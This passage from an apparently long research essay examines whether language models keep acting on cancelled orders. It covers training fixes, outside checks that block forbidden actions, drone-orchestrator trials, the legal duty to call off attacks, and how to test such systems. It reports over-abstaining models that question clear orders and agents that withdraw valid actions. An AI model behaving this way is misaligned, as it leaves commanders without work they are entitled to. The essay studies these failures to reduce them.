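The wording seems the most likely cause. In the list, only the heading separates a withdrawn rule from a current one, so a model that gives the heading too little weight treats the withdrawn rule as current. Some entries also become double negatives, such as "do not follow: no commas". Zhu's note instead states the requirement and its cancellation in the same sentence. The earlier answers may matter too, since Llama's dialogue could contain several replies written under the old rule, while Qwen's contained none.

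Other results suggest that naming what a model should avoid is not harmful in itself. After the first training stage, Llama relapsed no more often when the list it wrote included the withdrawn rules (25.4%) than did a version that listed only current ones (27.6%). In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models mentioned a concept in 10.0% of texts when the prompt left it out and in none when the prompt told them to avoid it, though the texts written under that instruction were slightly closer in meaning to the concept.

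However, naming something the model should avoid can backfire. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested requests such as asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The ban made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of the cases where the model used the word anyway, and in 13% of the cases where it avoided it. In most failures, the ban was too weak to stop the word but did not make it more likely. Withdrawing an order is also different from banning a word, since a user who withdraws a ban on commas allows commas but does not require them.

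Nobody has yet tried both wordings on the same model and task, so the cause remains unknown. Testing each model with the list and with the note, on both kinds of task, would separate the effects of wording, model and task. Compiled orders avoid the risk because they don't mention cancelled orders. If a drone's software has to mention a cancellation, the evidence favors a full sentence that includes the replacement over a list of old orders.

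Zhu's compiled orders reduced relapse, but Llama's perfect list of current rules did not. This may be because the old dialogue stayed in place, so Llama could still copy answers that followed the withdrawn rules.

### Training for tasks that arrive in pieces

Most other training work deals with users who reveal a task gradually, the problem that Laban and colleagues measured. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained models to abstain from answering when information is missing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded correct final answers. In a tenth of the main training conversations, they withheld part of the problem and rewarded the model for abstaining. Training started with complete problems in one message, then progressed from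 problems split into two pieces up to five.

When a task was split across several messages, Qwen3-8B kept 62.6% of its single-message performance before training and 75.1% after. The share of incomplete problems it identified as unsolvable rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. The gain was uneven. After training, the model kept 94.3% of its performance on maths, which was in the training data, but only 53.7% on commands for software tools, which were not.

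Li and colleagues varied the share of incomplete problems used to train a smaller version, Qwen3-1.7B, and found that too many made it abstain from problems it could have solved. When 10% of the problems were incomplete, the model kept 71.9% of its single-message performance and recognised 68.4% of incomplete problems. At 50%, it recognised 92.8% of them but kept only 27.4% of its performance. A drone's model that abstained this readily would keep questioning clear orders.

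Abstaining also doesn't help when an order is complete and the commander later changes it. The drone should go to Bridge A when it receives the base order, and leave when message 1 arrives. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They tested training on maths problems in which the user first gave wrong numbers and then corrected them. They rewarded a model for correct answers and for answers close to what it would write given the whole corrected problem in one message. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the corrected problems rose from 66.9% to 82.2%. Rewarding correct answers alone did about as well, at 83.6%.

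Preference training lowered accuracy on these corrections in all four models tested, and accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 52.2%. This may be because the preferred answers came from single-message versions of the problems. Varshney and Yadav instead took both answers in each pair from the same conversation, and most of their worse answers contained the exact error they wanted to remove. The difference in results suggests that the choice of pairs matters a great deal, though neither experiment isolated its effect.

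A model can also act as its own teacher. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to answer a problem given in pieces as they would if it came in one message. Llama-3.1-8B's score on maths problems given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, matching its 71.5% with all the pieces in one message. Their simulated user never changed a detail, but in a small extra test, the trained Llama did about as well when the user gave false values and later corrected them. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, deleted the model's earlier replies from the teacher's copy of the conversation, so that the model would learn not to build on its own mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on tasks given in pieces rose from 52.8% to 66.1%.

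*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) trains a model to rewrite its notes after each message and answer from the notes alone. This removes the old text that could lead it back to a superseded order, but the model cannot recover an order missing from its notes.

These methods can reduce persistence failures, and some help with corrections. None of the experiments measured relapse after a user cancelled an order without replacing it.

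### Training an agent to stop the right actions

In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained agents for a situation closer to a chain of command. In a simulated purchasing office, the agent prepares actions that depend on evidence and permissions. When someone revokes a permission or orders a stop, the agent should withdraw the affected actions and leave the others alone.

Four trained versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B withdrew 46% to 86% of the actions they should have withdrawn, depending on the version and the test. Three untrained models withdrew at most 6%. The untrained models ran at lower numerical precision, so training may not explain the whole gap.

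Some of the gain came from withdrawing too many actions. One trained version wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had valid support from another source. Versions trained on such cases made this error at most once. But they often made mistakes with delegated permissions, some of which should lapse when the original permission does, while others should remain in force. In one test, they correctly withdrew 26 to 41 of 55 dependent actions, compared with 13 for the version with simpler training, but kept only 6 to 9 of 18 independent ones, compared with 12.

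The trained models also did worse on a rule that the training left out. The instructions prohibited certain combinations of actions and required the agent to limit the last action in the combination. Two larger untrained models did so in 13 and 14 of 19 cases, and the trained versions in at most 3. Abouzahra trained each version only once, so the exact counts could change in another run. An average score would have hidden all these errors. If the brigade revokes permission for low flight, an examiner should check both that the drone climbs and that it keeps watching Road B.

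### What an outside check adds

Training makes a forbidden action less likely, but it cannot stop one that the model still proposes. In Abouzahra's tests on new kinds of scenario, the three versions with the fuller training proposed at least one forbidden action in 19% to 55% of episodes. A program that compared the same proposals with the simulator's record blocked every forbidden action. That result was certain in advance because the program had the correct record. The agents also never had to respond to a refusal. The result still shows that such a check can work with an unreliable model if the record is correct.

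Suppose a trained model relapses on 9.4% of occasions, as Llama did, and a flight offers five independent occasions. The chance of at least one relapse is

1 − 0.906⁵ ≈ 0.39

If a check stops 19 out of 20 of these actions, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 2%.

A check can also enforce a new kind of order as soon as someone writes a test for it, whereas Llama's lists became unreliable on rules outside its training. Unlike a trained model's weights, the check leaves a log of each refused command and the order it would have broken, which an investigator can read after the flight.

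But blocking a command does not produce a better one. If the model keeps proposing to fly to Bridge A, the software can block the flight every time, but Bridge C will still be unwatched.

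## How far the evidence applies to military tasking

The experiments on changed orders mostly used Python functions, format rules, maths problems and purchasing steps. Whether their results hold for a drone depends on what military systems use language models for and which models they can run.

### Systems on trial

In January 2026 the US military opened a contest for software that would take orders much like those in the surveillance flight. Companies could win up to $100 million for an orchestrator, which turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for unmanned vehicles, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the sponsoring organisations, wants people to command in plain language, stating the desired effects, constraints, timing and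 priorities, instead of clicking through menus.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes sample orders from the guidance for companies. One tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo. Even an order this short is hard to amend without ambiguity. If the next message is "Move 200 metres north", the vehicles should stop holding position, but it is unclear whether they should keep saving battery and whether the Line Bravo exception still applies.

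Neither the launch announcement nor the department's update of 19 November 2026 mentions language models. The update, summarised in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), promises results only when the contest ends. Press reports provide better evidence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the selected companies, and that its technology would translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. Two of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the technology would not operate the swarm or have any authority over weapons and targets. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were also competing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest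 After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google's proposal succeeded, but the company withdrew after an internal ethics review.

At least some entries probably use a language model to take orders. Order tracking still matters when the model only translates, because a model that misreads "Cancel my last" sends the vehicles a well-formed instruction with the wrong content.

A planned Pentagon command for drones and robots may soon be a large user of the software. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Max Strasiser, one of the two officials leading that work, also manages the department's unmanned systems programmes.

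Other military systems use language models for work less directly tied to controlling vehicles. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several American ones, including Thunderforge, which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building to draft operations plans and orders. A person should read such a draft before anyone acts on it, but a model that drafts a fragmentary order from an outdated base order could still put a cancelled task back into an official document.

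### Military experiments so far

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested an early system in which a commander revises a battle plan by conversation. GPT-4-Turbo received a mission, a map and a list of units, and gave each unit one command in a military version of the video game StarCraft II. They then sent it two fixed messages. In the first, they told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. In the second, they assigned the scout to a bridge and sent every other unit except the aviation towards the enemy's artillery. In the paper's example plan, the aviation units kept their task after the second message. Average game scores rose with the feedback.

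Both messages added requirements, and neither withdrew one. Both also came before the battle. Once it started, each unit followed its one command to the end, so no order changed while a unit was carrying it out.

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, studied a case closer to the surveillance drone. They simulated a checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots. Four models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters ran on an ordinary desktop processor without a graphics chip. For each command, the software looked up the three most relevant standing rules, added the vehicles' current positions and asked the model for a list of actions. The same model, with a different prompt, then checked the list.

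The test command closest to a changed order was a message that the trouble at the west gate was over, followed by "Resume normal checkpoint security." Like message 4 in the surveillance flight, it brings back an earlier arrangement without describing it. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, succeeded on all ten test commands, while the other three models succeeded half the time on the commands about recovering from an event. Ten commands are far too few to rank models. Another command told the system to send everything to the east gate, against a rule that every gate must keep at least one vehicle. Some models obeyed and left the other gates unwatched.

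The look-up step could cause persistence failures even with a perfect model. If it returned only the top three results and the ban on crossing the river ranked fourth in relevance, the model would never receive the ban.

Drinkall's experiment put GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 through 90 simulated crises and counted strikes on civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. A measure of the civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. This looks like models following a standing restriction less closely over time, although a worsening crisis could produce the same rise.

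None of these three experiments withdraws an order and then checks whether the model still carries it out.

### From civilian tests to military orders

The case for expecting the same errors in a military system therefore rests on the civilian tests, and it needs five premises:

1. A language model turns the commander's messages into commands for the vehicles.
2. The model works from a conversation that still contains superseded orders.
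3. The causes of the errors do not depend on the subject of the orders.
4. The model is about as prone to these errors as the models in the tests.
5. Nothing else in the system stops the resulting action.

Bloomberg's reporting makes it likely that a language model is used, but whether it reads the whole conversation depends on the software's design. If the software passed on only the newest message, the model would have no old order to copy, but it also couldn't interpret "Cancel my last". The system therefore has to keep the earlier orders somewhere. If it keeps them in an order record, errors in that record matter more than relapse to an old order.

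The causes researchers have proposed are fairly general. A withdrawn instruction stays in the text and competes with the current one, whether it concerns a helper function or a bridge. The frequency of the error is harder to generalize, since the relapse rate varied widely even within Zhu's test. It seems reasonable to expect the same kinds of error from a drone's model, but not to assume the same rate.

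Scripted users never notice a mistake, which makes the tests harsher than real life in one respect. A commander who sees the drone heading for Bridge A can call it back. The tests are too easy in other respects, because the users' messages are typed and complete, and most change one thing at a time. A commander on a noisy radio may change three things at once and leave out half the details. Breaking Defense expects voice control to be the contest's biggest challenge, and a model that receives a misheard order cannot track it correctly. Formal written orders, though, can be tidier than any message in the civilian tests.

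The premise about the model is the weakest if the system can use a leading model. The two stronger models in Zhu's study never relapsed, and several frontier models handled dozens of changing constraints in Guo and colleagues' purchasing and scheduling scenarios. Leading models still make errors, though. For example, GPT 5.5 lost accuracy when the user replaced the task.

A drone may have no access to such a model. Under the contest guidance, the orchestrator must work with intermittent connections and may eventually have to run without the cloud. Solanki and colleagues' models fit on one desktop processor, but three of the four are about as large as the model that relapsed in Zhu's test. They were also compressed to 4-bit numbers, and *Compress and Forget* found that this kind of compression strengthens interference from old values. However, small models keep improving, and a large vehicle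 can carry better hardware than a small one.

If the commander cancels a task while the connection is down, the drone can carry on with the old task even if the model at headquarters applies the change correctly. The guidance calls for "preventing false assumptions of control", which here means the commander's screen should show the cancellation as sent but not yet received.

Elsewhere in the system, a program with a correct record of the orders can block a wrong action. Solanki and colleagues' second check is a weaker safeguard, because text that misleads a model when it plans may also mislead it when it checks the plan.

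On this evidence, buyers have good reason to test all such systems for both persistence failures and relapse, and to test most thoroughly those that run a small model on board.

### The legal duty to call off an attack

A surveillance drone that reverts to a superseded order may send one unwanted report, but an armed system that does so could carry out an attack that someone has already called off. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross regards a similar duty as customary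 law, which can bind states outside the treaty.

An attack that the commander suspends to let a bus pass may resume once the bus has gone. But if the commander cancels the attack because the target has turned out to be a clinic, a later "Carry on with the original plan" should not reinstate it.

Perfect order tracking would not discharge this duty, because the duty arises from facts about the target. A model that follows only the orders in force will still continue an attack that nobody has thought to cancel. Tracking does ensure that the model stops the attack once someone cancels it.

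A cancellation also has to take effect in time. In Solanki and colleagues' simulation, the average time from command to completed action ranged from 4.17 to 6.79 seconds, depending on the model. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers about 125 metres in 4.17 seconds. Their software also holds a low-battery alert in a queue until the current mission ends. If it queued a cancellation the same way, it would reach the model only after the vehicle had finished the cancelled task. A separate stop control that sends the cancellation straight to the vehicle would avoid the queue, the model's delay and any error in interpreting it.

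US weapons policy has a related requirement. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), a weapon system must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, notes that the people who authorise or operate such systems must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms such as the surveillance drone.

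The rule about ending engagements assumes that the system has the current limits. If the commander shrinks the permitted area at 1000 and the weapon is still using the old boundary at 1005, it can be outside the new limits and still pass its own position check, so nothing prompts it to stop.

The 2023 wording may no longer be current. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied forces, and asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing.

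### A test built from real order formats

A military test can keep the structure of the civilian experiments and replace their content. The examiner writes a base order in the five-paragraph format, containing perhaps 30 separate orders, and attaches the unit's standing procedures. The model controls simulated vehicles through the same commands it would use in the field. The examiner then issues changes to the orders in the forms that armies use.

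| Message | Acts on an order not in force | Drops an order in force |
|---|---|---|
| Written fragmentary order: watch Bridge C instead of Bridge A, all other paragraphs "No Change" | Camera returns to Bridge A | Stops watching Road B |
| By radio: "Stop the routine reports" | Sends a report at the next quarter hour | Fails to report a contact |
| By radio: "Hold the routine reports until 1400" | Sends a routine report at 1345 | Sends none after 1400 |
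| Warning order: prepare to move to Bridge D | Moves before the order to move | Leaves its current bridge unwatched |
| Change 5 arrives after change 6, which cancelled it | Carries out change 5 | Ignores the rest of change 6 |

Two officers should separately write an answer key for each dialogue. Where the keys agree, the model makes an error if it departs from them. Where they disagree, the examiner scores whether the model asks which reading is meant or acts in a way that fits both.

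Each dialogue also needs three matched versions. In the first, the commander gives an order and then cancels it. In the second, the commander gives the order and never cancels it, which shows whether the model would have carried it out at all. In the third, the commander never gives the order, which helps identify coincidences, such as a drone pointing its camera at Bridge A only because it is flying past. In half the dialogues, the model should have carried out the order several times before the commander cancels it, a condition missing from Zhu's test.

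The simulator's log records the score and the arrival time of each message. The examiner should break the link at random so that some messages arrive late or all at once.

Every test is worth running twice, first with the order record and other safeguards on, then with them off. The first run shows what would reach the vehicles, and the second shows how much the system depends on the safeguards. That dependence matters because a new kind of order may arrive before anyone has written a check for it.

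### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the system makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the chance of that clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. That gives n × p ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3 / n

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. The same rule limits what some earlier error-free results can show.

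| Result | Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B in Solanki and colleagues' simulation | 10 | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B with real tools and a cancelled step | 50 | 6% |
| Qwen3-Max in Zhu's programming test | 600 | 0.5% |
| Target for a military test | 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The approximation is poor for very small samples, so the 26% comes from the exact equation. The rule would give 30%.)

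Qwen3-Max's perfect record is thus compatible with one relapse in every 200 cancellations. The true rate could be even higher, because the 600 trials reused the same 67 problems and so were not fully independent. A military test would have the same weakness if it drew 3,000 cancellations from only 100 dialogues. A model that misunderstands one dialogue may fail all 30 cancellations in it, so 3,000 clean trials would be weaker evidence than 3,000 independent ones. Using more dialogues with fewer cancellations each would give better evidence.

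Requiring zero errors also fails some good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would still make at least one error in 3,000 trials about 26% of the time. The examiner can plan for this by choosing a larger number of trials in advance. With one error allowed, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so about 4,700 trials would be enough.

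Writing enough different dialogues is the hard part, and the count restarts whenever the developer changes the model, its instructions or the checking program. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. At Gemma-2B's 4.17 seconds per command, 3,000 single commands take about three and a half hours, though full dialogues would take several times longer.

Whether a relapse rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the order. A force that sends 500 cancellations a month would have a 39% chance of at least one relapse each month. That may be tolerable when the cancelled orders are for routine reports, but hardly when they are for attacks.

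### Comparing the model with a human staff

People get cancellations wrong too, so judging the model fairly requires knowing their error rate on the same work. We cannot estimate that rate from the misrouted messages to USS Liberty, because a single disaster does not show how many cancellations went through without trouble.

The examiner can measure staff officers' error rate by giving them the same dialogues at the same pace and scoring the commands they issue. If officers make errors on 2% of cancellations, 500 trials would produce about ten errors, enough to place their rate between 1% and 4%. At two minutes per trial, that is about 17 hours in total, which a group of ten could finish in a morning. Some of them should do it short of sleep, since officers often work that way in the field.

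Even if models and officers misread orders equally often, the models' errors could pose a greater risk. Ten officers who each read a cancellation will probably not all misread it the same way, and one may correct the others, whereas ten drones running copies of one model can easily make the same mistake at once. If a single orchestrator model relays one operator's orders to the whole fleet, one misread cancellation could keep every vehicle on the old task.
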